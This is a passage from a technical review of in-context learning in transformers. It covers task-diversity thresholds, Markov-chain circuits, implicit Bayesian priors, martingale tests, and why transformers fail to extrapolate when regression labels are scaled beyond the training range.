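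A Gaussian has none of the finer statistics (its cumulants beyond the covariance are zero), so removing them from the task list should delay memorisation even if the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this in transformers and found a substantial delay. They conclude that what matters is how Gaussian the listed tasks are, not how many there are. This explains the order of learning better than the accuracy. In eight dimensions with 16 examples, the best single gradient step leaves about 37% of the label variance unexplained, whereas ridge regression leaves about 3%, and the transformers of Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression.

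Researchers disagree about whether a network above the threshold keeps generalising however long it trains. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reject the claim that further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached ridge regression throughout training but approached dMMSE faster, and they expect it to move away from ridge regression eventually. Both observations can be true, because Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on far fewer tasks, so their runs don't show what would happen at 2¹⁵ tasks.

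It is also unclear whether the number of tasks is the right variable, because adding tasks leaves less data for each when the total is fixed. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two and finds that having less data per task causes the shift away from recall, while widening the model changes only where the shift occurs. When each task had enough data, the networks kept recalling stored tasks. But data per task can't fully explain the regression results. Raventós and colleagues gave each task about 15,600 sequences with 2¹⁵ tasks and the largest batches, twice as many as with 2¹⁴ tasks and the smallest batches. Adding data still moved the network with 2¹⁵ tasks towards ridge regression and the one with 2¹⁴ tasks away from it.

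### Four algorithms for Markov chains

The evidence in the regression studies comes mostly from predictions. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) also identified the circuits. Each of their tasks is a Markov chain over ten visible states, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain is defined by its transition matrix, a table of these probabilities. They drew M matrices, kept them fixed, and trained a transformer to predict the next state. The transformer had two attention layers, each followed by a small feedforward network.

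Gibson and colleagues compared the network's output with four predictors. Two use only the context, one predicting from how often each state has occurred and the other from how often each state has followed the current one. The other two identify which of the M chains produced the context, either from state frequencies or from pairs of neighbouring states, and then use that chain's stored transition matrix. To find the circuit behind each predictor, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed.

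A two-state example shows how far apart the four can be on an unseen chain. Suppose the network has trained on two chains, which stay in their current state with probability 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The test chain stays with probability 0.1. After 100 jumps, the context has about as many A's as B's, and the current state is A.

| Algorithm | Circuit | On unseen chains | Probability of A next |
|---|---|---|---|
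| Count states | The first attention layer averages over the whole context, and the first feedforward network turns the average into a prediction | Works, but ignores the current state | 0.5 |
| Count pairs | An induction head: the first attention layer attaches to each state the one before it, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed | Works as well as possible | about 0.1 |
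| Recall from state frequencies | The same averaging, after which both feedforward networks combine the average with the current state to retrieve a stored matrix | Uses stored chains with similar frequencies | 0.75 |
| Recall from pairs | The first layer encodes neighbouring pairs, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last feedforward network decodes the average | Uses the stored chain with the most similar jumps | 0.6 |

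In the third row, both stored chains visit A and B equally often, so the frequencies can't distinguish them and the prediction is the average of 0.9 and 0.6. In the fourth row, the pairs clearly favour the chain that stays with probability 0.6, although it describes the test chain poorly. Recalling from pairs gives the exact posterior when the prior is the list of stored chains.

The evidence for the recall circuit includes an intervention by Gibson and colleagues. They took the averaged code, which they call a task vector, from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition matrix. They also found that the task vector encodes the probabilities of the listed chains better than it encodes the jump statistics.

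All their networks started by counting states. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then began to recall those chains, first from state frequencies and gradually from pairs of states. With more chains, an induction head formed abruptly and the networks counted pairs. In an intermediate range, they later switched from counting pairs to recall, which is another case of transient generalisation. The time before this switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues extrapolate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which pair counting should last indefinitely.

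The two thresholds seem to have different causes. The first depends on how quickly the network learns each circuit. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the pair-counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity, it rose about tenfold. The second threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In a simplified model of the recall circuit, it depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the decoder, and removing one of the decoder's hidden layers lowered it by a factor of ten.

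These circuits come close to what the strong thesis requires, since they can be used to compute what the network should do with a chain it has never seen. But with a large task vector and many chains, the stripped-down model also learned to count pairs through the same steps of encoding, averaging and decoding. Identifying this type of circuit is therefore not enough to predict whether it will recall or generalise, because that depends on what its decoder has learned.

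### A topic model with predictable thresholds

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, use a simpler task that lets them calculate in advance how much data each solution needs. A topic is a list of probabilities for V tokens, and a document is T tokens drawn independently from one topic. The posterior under a list of M topics is an average of the topics, weighted by how well each fits the document so far. For a new topic, the best prediction is the add-one rule, which gives a token that has occurred c times among the first t a probability of (c + 1)/(t + V).

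One-layer transformers were trained on either 32 or 8,192 topics, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and documents of length 128. The transformer trained on 32 topics matched the posterior over those topics on documents drawn from them. On documents from new topics, it did worse than giving every token the same probability. With 8,192 training topics, the transformer's losses on both kinds of document followed those of the add-one rule.

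The theory counts the numbers that a learner must estimate. The list contains about MV of them, so specialising in it becomes possible at around

N = MV/T

training documents. The add-one rule belongs to a family of linear maps with V² parameters. Learning it pays off once the estimation error is smaller than the gain over uniform guessing, which happens at around

N = V²/(2TG)

documents, where G is the average gain per token. The second number does not depend on M. For 64 tokens and documents of length 128, G is about 0.18 nats, so the add-one rule becomes worth learning at around 90 documents. Specialisation becomes possible at 16 documents for 32 topics but only at about 4,100 for 8,192 topics. With 32 topics, the network can therefore specialise before it has any reason to learn the general rule, whereas with 8,192 there is a wide range of corpus sizes in which only the general rule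 is within reach. The two numbers are equal at about 180 topics.

Neither formula has fitted parameters, and trained transformers followed both across different vocabularies, document lengths and numbers of topics. From this, Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transient generalisation is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless a limit on the model or its training stops the network from specialising.

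A shortage of data can hardly explain why the network trained on 2¹⁵ regression tasks kept to ridge regression. In the topic model, specialisation sets in at roughly one training token for each number in the list. A list of that many regression tasks in eight dimensions contains 262,144 numbers, and Raventós and colleagues trained on about 2 billion labels, nearly 8,000 for each number. A label and a token don't carry the same amount of information, but with so many labels, the cause must be the network's size, its optimiser or a preference for simpler solutions.

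### Predicting the choice from loss and complexity

Two related explanations rely on a preference for simplicity. Carroll and colleagues propose that training balances loss against complexity, and that this balance shifts over time. In their account, the network first approximates ridge regression because it is simpler, then moves toward dMMSE once dMMSE's lower loss outweighs its complexity. To support this, they estimated complexity from trained networks by measuring how the loss behaves around each network's parameters.

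Wurgaft and colleagues turn the same idea into a formula that uses no network parameters. They treat the memorising predictor (dMMSE, in regression) and the generalising one (ridge regression) as two hypotheses about the training data. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the difference in training loss between the two predictors. It counts in favour of memorising, and its weight grows with training, though more slowly than the number of steps. ΔK is the difference in complexity. To estimate it, they wrote each predictor as a short program, added any data it needs, and measured how small standard compression software could make the result. The memorising program has to include the whole list, so it gets longer as M grows. They raised each size to a power β before taking the difference, to allow for how strongly a transformer penalises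 complexity. The predicted output is then

p · (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalising prediction), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The formula reproduces the main findings. When t is small, ΔK dominates and the network generalises. It changes over when η = 0, that is, at

t = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list makes ΔK larger and ΔL smaller, and the exponent is greater than 1, so the time to memorisation grows faster than the list. If the list is so long that the two predictors hardly differ, memorisation can take longer than any feasible training run, and the delay would look like a permanent threshold.

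They tested the formula on regression, on a classification task and on a task of the same kind as the topic model. Across these they varied the context length, task dimension and network width, for a total of 72 combinations with eleven training runs each. For each combination, they fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the checkpoints and list lengths and kept the rest for testing. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average, and it did about as well on the held-out conditions. Wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity, and they memorised more. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues, who found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small model.

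The formula predicts the behaviour of these networks very well without using their weights, but its three constants come from fitting it to the predictions of trained networks, separately for each combination. The compression measure also failed in three classification conditions, where Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get good results. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to memorisation, which the formula doesn't predict. Lowering the rate during training brought them closer to memorisation, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

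The bigger limitation is that the fit used only sequences from listed tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues name new tasks as the next step, but the formula's prediction for them is questionable because p is the same for every context. In the earlier example with training tasks −1 and +1, a test task of 5 gives a posterior mean of 1 under the list and 4.9 under the Gaussian prior. A network with p = ½ should estimate about 2.95. A statistician who was equally unsure between the two priors would answer 4.9, because the list explains the context worse by about 300 nats. The two approaches give nearly the same answer on contexts from the listed tasks, so the good fit doesn't show which of them describes the network on a new task.

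## Whether the learned algorithm is a posterior under another prior

Ridge regression is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, so defenders of the Bayesian description have a strong reply to the evidence so far. When a network trained on a long list of tasks stops matching dMMSE and matches ridge regression, it may only have replaced the list with this broader prior. The choice would then be between two priors rather than between a posterior and an algorithm.

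The reply is correct for that network. Ridge regression and the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior are the same formula, so no experiment on the network's predictions can distinguish them. Other learned algorithms may not match the posterior under any prior, and even if one does, knowing the prior may not help predict what the network does next.

### What the complete class theorem guarantees

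A general result in statistical decision theory supports the defender. A decision rule turns data into an answer, such as an estimate of w. Its risk on a task is its average loss over the data the task could generate. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The simplest case of the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald and David Blackwell, has finitely many tasks and finite risks. In that case, under standard technical conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, meaning that it has the lowest average risk under some prior over the tasks.

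*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a geometric proof. With two tasks, each rule can be plotted as a point (R₁, R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are its risks on the first and second task. Choosing at random between two rules can give any point on the line segment between them, so the set of all points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this set, where some line π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ = constant touches the set without cutting through it. The coefficients π₁ and π₂ are nonnegative, and once scaled to sum to one, they are the prior probabilities under which the rule has the lowest average risk. Conversely, a Bayes rule with finite average risk is admissible if its prior gives every task a positive probability.

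Regression weights can take infinitely many values, so the theorem needs stronger conditions, which *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews. If the set of tasks is compact (for weight vectors, closed and bounded) and the risks vary continuously from task to task, admissible rules are still Bayes rules. If the weights are unbounded, an admissible rule may only be a limit of Bayes rules, or may need an improper prior, which has infinite total mass, and even these weaker results require further conditions. For example, the sample mean is an admissible estimate of the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution, but no proper prior yields it exactly. The Bayes estimates under normal priors approach it as the prior variance grows, just as ridge regression approaches OLS on noisy data. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008)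 proves results of the same type for rules that output a whole predictive distribution.

A defender can therefore find a prior, or something close to one, for a wide range of sensible rules. But training doesn't guarantee an admissible rule, and even good procedures can be inadmissible. A strong classical method for estimating hidden rates from Poisson counts first finds the distribution of rates that makes the counts most probable, then uses that distribution as the prior. Cannella and colleagues prove that this method is inadmissible when the upper limit on the rates is a whole number of at least 3.

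The theorem also covers only one decision problem at a time, with a fixed noise level, input distribution and number of examples. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a rule can be admissible at every number of examples but need a different prior for each. The theorem also doesn't constrain answers to contexts that no task can produce, because those answers don't affect any risk.

### One gradient step has no prior

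The best single layer of linear attention is a trained network for which no prior exists. With one input dimension, N examples, noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², the two estimates of the slope are

- ridge regression: Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²)
- one gradient step: aΣxy / N, which equals Σxy / (N/a).

Ridge regression and the gradient step have the same numerator, but ridge regression divides by a number that depends on the inputs in the context, while the gradient step always divides by N/a. For standard Gaussian inputs and τ² = 1, the earlier formula for the best a gives N/a = N + 2 + σ², so the layer computes the ridge estimate with Σx² replaced by N + 2 in every context.

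This does little harm if Σx² hardly varies, as in long contexts from the training distribution, or if noise dominates. With ten examples and a noise variance of 100, ridge regression divides by about 110, give or take 4.5, and the gradient step divides by 112. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression divides by about 10.25, give or take 4.5, and the gradient step divides by 12.25, so the two estimates often differ considerably.

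To turn the gradient step into a posterior mean, one would need a prior variance that makes the two denominators equal. In the low-noise case this requires

0.25/τ² = 12.25 − Σx².

The prior variance would have to be 0.04 when Σx² is 6, 0.11 when it is 10, and 1 when it is 12. The prior would then depend on the inputs, although the inputs contain no information about the task. When Σx² exceeds 12.25, as it does in about 27% of training contexts, no prior works. The layer's estimate is further from zero than the OLS estimate in these contexts, while a Gaussian prior centred on zero always pulls the estimate towards zero. Non-Gaussian priors don't work either, because with Gaussian noise only a Gaussian prior gives a posterior mean proportional to Σxy for all possible labels.

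When Σx² exceeds 12.25, OLS has a lower risk than the layer for every value of w. A rule that copies the layer but switches to OLS in those contexts therefore dominates the layer. The layer that minimises the training loss is inadmissible, so the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it.

Noiseless data give a simpler proof that no prior over linear tasks can reproduce one gradient step. If every label is exactly w·x, the posterior gives all its probability to weight vectors that fit every example, so their average also fits every example, whatever the prior. One gradient step usually doesn't fit them all. In one dimension, its estimate is the true w multiplied by aΣx²/N, and that factor equals 1 only by coincidence.

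For the same reason, no prior that allows the true w can explain the errors that the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues made on tripled inputs. Supposing that the network acts as if the labels were noisy doesn't explain them either. A ridge penalty matters less as the inputs grow, so a Gaussian prior with a fixed noise level implies a smaller relative error on tripled inputs than on ordinary ones. The network's relative error was instead about a hundred times larger on tripled inputs.

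### Sampling the implicit prior

Most networks don't have a formula to compare with ridge regression term by term, but a researcher can still look for an implicit prior by sampling from the network. Aswadi and colleagues do this with predictive Monte Carlo, in which the model continues a context with its own outputs.

The method relies on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of their items. Any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a hidden task from some prior, then drawing each item independently given that task. The task can be recovered from an infinitely long sequence; for a coin, it is the long-run share of heads. So if a network's output is exchangeable, the share of heads in a long continuation it generates is approximately one draw from its implicit posterior.

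Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins whose bias was uniform between 0 and 1. After a context with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the exact posterior. Besides linear regression, they also studied draws from an urn with 12 symbols and Markov chains with ten states. With eight training tasks for the urns and four for the chains, the samples again matched the training tasks and the posterior over them, though less clearly for the chains. In all three families, as the number of training tasks grew, the sampled posterior moved towards the posterior under the broad prior from which those tasks were drawn.

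For the urns and the Markov chains, samples matched the posterior under the training prior about as well when the context came from a new task as when it came from an ordinary one. In regression, samples on new tasks had matched neither posterior. The urn and Markov chain results are evidence in favour of the original Bayesian description, because the training prior correctly predicted how these networks treat an unfamiliar task, but they come from very short task lists.

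Samples can also reveal differences that point predictions don't. Suppose a regression task has two weights and the only example has input (1, 1) and label 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior spread evenly around the weights (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior, under which some weights are likely to be exactly zero, gives a posterior split mostly between two clusters, one for each weight that might account for the label. By symmetry, its mean is also (0.5, 0.5), so both posteriors predict 0 for the query (1, −1). Under the Gaussian prior, the most likely labels are near 0, while under the spike-and-slab prior they are near two separate values on either side of 0. A noisy label for that query would move the two posterior means by different amounts. A network that matches ridge regression's point predictions on short contexts may therefore have a quite different implicit prior. In the urn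 experiments, the switch from the list to the broad prior showed up in the samples but not in the predictions at the context length tested.

The samples represent a posterior only if the network's output is exchangeable, at least in the long run. On ordinary contexts they match a known posterior, which is some evidence that this condition holds. But on new regression tasks they match no known posterior, and Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical test of whether the network has an unfamiliar posterior or none at all.

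### A different prior for every context length

The networks that Cannella and colleagues trained on Poisson counts ignore the number of counts, so they behave like a fractional posterior on contexts longer than those in training. If n is the training length and m the test length, the posterior weight of a candidate distribution G is

weight of G ∝ prior(G) × (likelihood of the counts under G)^α, with α = n/m.

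To test the formula, Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on priors with only 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, so they could compute the posterior exactly for any α. They picked candidates on which even the exact posterior makes sizeable errors, so that a close match would be informative. Across several training and test lengths, the transformers' output was closest to the posterior with α ≈ n/m.

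A coin shows whether such a network has merely adopted another prior. Suppose training used n tosses and a uniform prior on the bias, and the test context has m tosses with h heads. The fractional posterior gives heads a probability of

(αh + 1)/(αm + 2) = (h + 1/α)/(m + 2/α).

The right-hand side is the ordinary posterior prediction under a Beta(1/α, 1/α) prior, a bell-shaped distribution centred on ½ that gets narrower as α falls. Another prior therefore exists, but it changes with context length. It is uniform at the training length, Beta(4, 4) at four times that length, and Beta(100, 100) at a hundred times.

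No single prior reproduces these networks' predictions at every context length. Under a fixed prior, the prediction approaches the observed share of heads as the context grows, or the closest share the prior allows. The networks' prediction stays at (nf + 1)/(n + 2) however long the context gets, where f is the observed share. With n = 8 and only heads, that is 0.9. Adjusting the likelihood while keeping the training prior made Bayes' rule predict these networks' outputs.

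### Martingale tests

The claim that a network follows some fixed prior can be tested without knowing the prior. Suppose a coin's bias has a uniform prior, and 3 of 5 tosses came up heads. The predicted probability of heads is 4/7. Another head would raise it to 5/8, and a tail would lower it to 4/8. The average of these two, weighted by the predicted probabilities of a head and a tail, is

(4/7)(5/8) + (3/7)(4/8) = 4/7.

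Every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data has the martingale property, whatever its prior. This means that its current prediction equals the average of its later predictions when the further data are drawn from its own predictive distribution. The fractional coin predictor does not have this property. Trained on 8 tosses and given 16 heads in a row, it predicts heads with probability 0.9, but its average prediction one toss later is about 0.895.

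Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin tosses and let it generate 25 or 100 more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor on the short continuations, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but violations were more common on the long ones. In the main test with draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

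Long continuations are a severe test because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short for this reason. The normal-distribution results, with continuations half as long as the context, are therefore better evidence against exact Bayesian prediction.

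Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much the departures increase log loss. Language models often change their predictions when the same examples are reordered, whereas a posterior for exchangeable data would not. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average excess log loss of a single ordering equals the excess loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a term for order sensitivity. After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, had a log loss 0.020 bits per toss higher than the Bayesian predictions. The excess was 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. In a harder test, in which the 7-billion-parameter model predicted a digit from a linear relationship, the excess was 0.131 bits after 100 examples.

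By an inequality in the same paper, an average excess of 0.020 bits still allows the predicted probability of heads to differ by about 17 percentage points between two orderings of the same tosses. Like a small training loss, a small average excess is also weak evidence about predictions in rare contexts.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Because of the early drift, the model's settled probabilities can also differ from its initial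 ones, so it's unclear which a defender should attribute to the model's prior.

Networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference don't clearly satisfy the martingale property either. According to Aswadi and colleagues, one team found that TabPFN, the network for tabular data, violates it. A second team found that TabPFN doesn't satisfy a weaker version of the property, although the uncertainty estimates derived from its continuations were still close to correct. A third team got no clear answer because the test required too much sampling.

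### Whether a recovered prior predicts anything new

A network can pass the martingale test perfectly and still behave in ways that its implicit prior doesn't determine. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a rule that starts at ½ and then predicts heads with a probability equal to the share of heads so far. The rule has the martingale property, but it is inadmissible under log loss because it gives tails a probability of zero when every flip so far has been heads.

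Starting from an empty context, this rule generates either only heads or only tails, so predictive Monte Carlo would recover a prior under which each coin always lands on the same side. Three heads and two tails are impossible under that prior, so the posterior is undefined and can't be used to derive what the rule does next. After those five flips, the rule predicts heads with probability 3/5, and its continuations look like those of a Bayesian with a Beta(3, 2) posterior.

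The alternative is to infer the prior from the network's behaviour on off-prior contexts. Such a prior is only a summary of the network's past answers until it correctly predicts the answer on a context that wasn't used to find it. For regression transformers above the task-diversity threshold, a single Gaussian prior passes this test, since it fits their answers on both training tasks and new ones. But ridge regression makes identical predictions, so the fit doesn't show whether the network is better described as computing a posterior or as running ridge regression.

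The single attention layer allows a fairer comparison. After training on the tasks −1 and +1, with ten examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the layer estimates a slope of 4.1 from data with w = 5. A Gaussian prior with variance 1/9 gives the same estimate, and so does a gradient step with a = 0.816. This first test fixes the one adjustable number in each description. In the second test, w is 1 and the inputs are three times larger. The layer returns 7.3, as the fitted gradient step predicts, whereas the fitted prior predicts 0.98.

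## Where standard transformers depart from the textbook algorithm

The single attention layer is a favourable case for the algorithmic description because its architecture can implement little else. A standard transformer also has softmax attention, normalisation layers that rescale each position's vector to a standard size, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks that act on each position separately. The textbook procedures have none of these parts. The procedures do share a property that makes it easy to test whether a standard transformer still follows any of them outside its training range.

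### What should happen when the labels grow

OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero, GD++ and Newton's iteration all estimate the weights as

ŵ = M(X) y,

where the matrix M depends on the inputs but not on the labels. For ridge regression, M(X) is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. For several gradient steps, it is a polynomial in XᵀX times Xᵀ. Multiplying every label by c therefore multiplies the prediction by c. Without noise, the squared error grows by c² and remains the same share of the label variance.

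The test covers the whole family of solvers, regardless of how many steps a solver takes or whether it stores its step sizes or computes them from the inputs. Changing the inputs is a less clean test, because a network that does run gradient descent will fail if its stored step size doesn't suit the new inputs.

The posterior passes this test under a Gaussian prior, where its mean is the ridge regression solution. It fails under a bounded prior, because the posterior mean stays within the prior's range however large the labels become. A network that fails the test isn't running a textbook solver, but it may still be following the posterior if its training prior was bounded.

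Garg and colleagues ran a version of this test by tripling the weight vectors, which triples the labels. The error of a solver in this family would have risen ninefold, from 0.0006 to 0.0054. The transformer's error was 0.028, about five times as large as that, though still only about 0.3% of the label variance.

### An error floor and a steep rise

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. Their contexts had 20 noiseless examples in five dimensions, so gradient descent converges to the exact answer up to rounding, with a squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers and compared the error at each depth with that of gradient descent after the same number of steps.

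At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than gradient descent's error does with each step, consistent with the Newton-like convergence that Fu and colleagues reported. But a network with 64 layers was hardly better than one with 32, and the best error was about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the rounding limit. The posterior mean is also exact on these contexts, so this remaining error is evidence against both descriptions, though an error of 10⁻⁸ rarely matters in practice.

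Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on standard Gaussian weight vectors, with inputs adjusted so that XᵀX had the same largest and smallest eigenvalues in every context. At test time, they made the labels ten times larger and kept the input distribution the same. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. A textbook solver's error would have risen by a factor of 100, so the remaining factor of a million is a departure from the textbook algorithm.

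The posterior doesn't predict this failure either. A Gaussian prior assigns nonzero density to weight vectors of every length, and 20 noiseless examples determine all five weights, so the posterior prediction is exact whatever the size of the weights. By contrast, the linear-attention models of von Oswald and colleagues stayed close to gradient descent when the task weights grew.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. They break gradient descent and Newton's iteration down into three operations: copying entries from one position to another, applying a linear map, and multiplying pairs of entries. Two-layer transformers learned the first two with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication, and adding attention heads or widening the network helped little. Liu and colleagues also prove that one layer of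 single-headed softmax attention can't exactly square the entries of every input.

A network that can't multiply exactly has to approximate products, and the training loss measures the approximation only on values that occur in training. For example, an MLP whose output is made of straight-line segments can follow x² closely between −3 and 3. Beyond the last bend, the output continues in a straight line. If that line has the slope of x² at 3, it gives 171 at x = 30, where the correct value is 900. Gradient descent multiplies inputs by labels, so larger labels can push these products outside the range where the approximation works.

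In principle, architectures that multiply directly don't have this limitation. Liu and colleagues studied linear attention and BaseConv, a type of layer that multiplies one linear function of its input by a convolution of another. A 100-layer BaseConv network with hand-set weights ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But BaseConv networks trained on the full regression task did as poorly as the transformers.

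They therefore gave three-layer networks the easier task of outputting the gradient for a given set of examples and a current estimate. An ordinary program took the gradient step and called the network again. They also adapted the learning rate to the noise in the training gradients and averaged successive updates. Both architectures then learned the gradient almost to rounding error. With larger targets, BaseConv lost 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer. Linear attention did nearly as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. So an architecture that can multiply exactly may still extrapolate badly, and the BaseConv network succeeded after researchers taught it the gradient rather than by finding an algorithm itself.

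### Coefficients beyond a bounded training range

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, applies a similar test to polynomials of degree one to six. The simplest task is a line a + bx, with a, b and all inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in training. At test time, the inputs keep this range, but a and b are drawn from between −σ and σ. The data has no noise, so two examples determine the line, and OLS makes no error at any σ.

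Naim and colleagues' 12-layer transformer was nearly perfect at σ = 1 but not at larger σ. The table gives its mean squared error, with two calculated rows for comparison.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Same, retrained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 12.18 | 35.98 |
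| Coefficients clipped to the training range | 0 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

The clipped row is roughly what the posterior predicts. Strictly, the posterior is undefined for a noiseless line with a coefficient outside the training range, because such a line has probability zero in training. With a little noise, equal for all labels, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting line that the prior allows. In long contexts, this replaces a coefficient of 4 with 1 and one of −3 with −1. The squared distance from a coefficient to the training range averages (σ − 1)³/(3σ). The slope's contribution to the error is a third of the intercept's, because x² averages 1/3, so the total error is 4(σ − 1)³/(9σ).

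An ideal Bayesian with this prior would therefore also collapse, somewhat earlier than the transformer. The collapse rules out OLS but isn't evidence against the posterior. By error size alone, OLS is closer at σ = 2, the two are about equally far off at σ = 3, and the posterior is much closer from σ = 5 on. But similar errors don't show that the network clips coefficients, because different wrong predictions can have the same average error.

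Naim and colleagues also multiplied the labels of ordinary contexts by a factor α. They then measured the ratio of the average size of the new predictions to α times the average size of the old ones. The ratio stayed close to 1 for OLS but fell well below 1 for the transformer as α grew. Longer training, different orders of training tasks and nonlinear input encoders changed the errors but did not remove the collapse.

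Widening the training range delayed the departure from the textbook algorithm. When training inputs and coefficients ranged between −5 and 5, the error at σ = 10 fell from 27.06 to 1.61.

With training between −10 and 10, a different failure appeared at small scales. At σ = 10 the error was 0.49, about 1% of the label variance, but at σ = 1 it was 0.13, about 30%. Every coefficient in this test lies inside the training range, and both OLS and the posterior are exact, so this result counts against both. The failure probably occurred because the training loss measures absolute error. The training labels had a variance of about 1,140, roughly ten thousand times 0.13, so predicting small labels more precisely would barely have reduced the loss.

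### How much normalisation and attention explain

Most transformers normalise each position's vector once more before reading out the answer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's d entries and divides by their standard deviation. The squared entries of the result add up to at most d, so its length is at most √d, or 16 for the 256 entries used here. The learned rescaling, shift and readout that follow all have fixed parameters. Naim and colleagues prove from this that the network's output cannot exceed some fixed number B, whatever the context.

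A network with a final normalisation layer therefore cannot pass the label-scaling test for every c. Normalisation inside the network does not rule out passing, because each layer adds its output to a running total that only the final layer normalises.

The bound doesn't explain where the transformer fails, though. As the table shows, a network trained without final normalisation has nearly the same errors as the original up to σ = 3 and somewhat larger ones at σ = 10. It also fails the test with multiplied labels. Removing the final normalisation from the original network after training raised its error to 434 even at σ = 1, because its readout had only received normalised vectors. Naim and colleagues conclude from the retrained network's failure that the original isn't just clipping the output of a correct internal rule.

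Their other suspect is attention. If one position's score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, softmax gives it a weight of at least

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)),

where n is the number of positions. With 40 positions and a lead of 6, one position gets at least 91% of the weight and the others share the rest. Naim and colleagues measured how many positions effectively contribute, using one divided by the sum of the squared weights. As they moved the query away from the training range and left the examples alone, this number fell in the first layer to an average of about 1.8.

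The evidence that concentrated attention causes the collapse is weak, though such attention could deprive the network of information. They measured the concentration while shifting the query, whereas the results in the table come from larger coefficients. Flattening the attention weights, after or throughout training, didn't prevent the failure. A network with linear attention, which has no softmax, had an error of 29.71 at σ = 10. In a network with no attention or normalisation, which averages the encodings of the examples, the error rose from 0.00007 at σ = 1 to 41.92 at σ = 10.

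Building the solver into the model did work. In a hybrid model, a transformer turns the inputs into 16 features without access to the labels, and an exact ridge regression then fits the labels. This model passes the label-scaling test by construction. Its error was 0.0007 at σ = 1 and 0.08 at σ = 10, just under 0.2% of the label variance in both cases. Dividing each context's labels by their scale and multiplying the prediction by that same scale also forces predictions to scale with the labels. This normalization helped at large σ but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.10.

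### Inputs and tasks outside the training subspace

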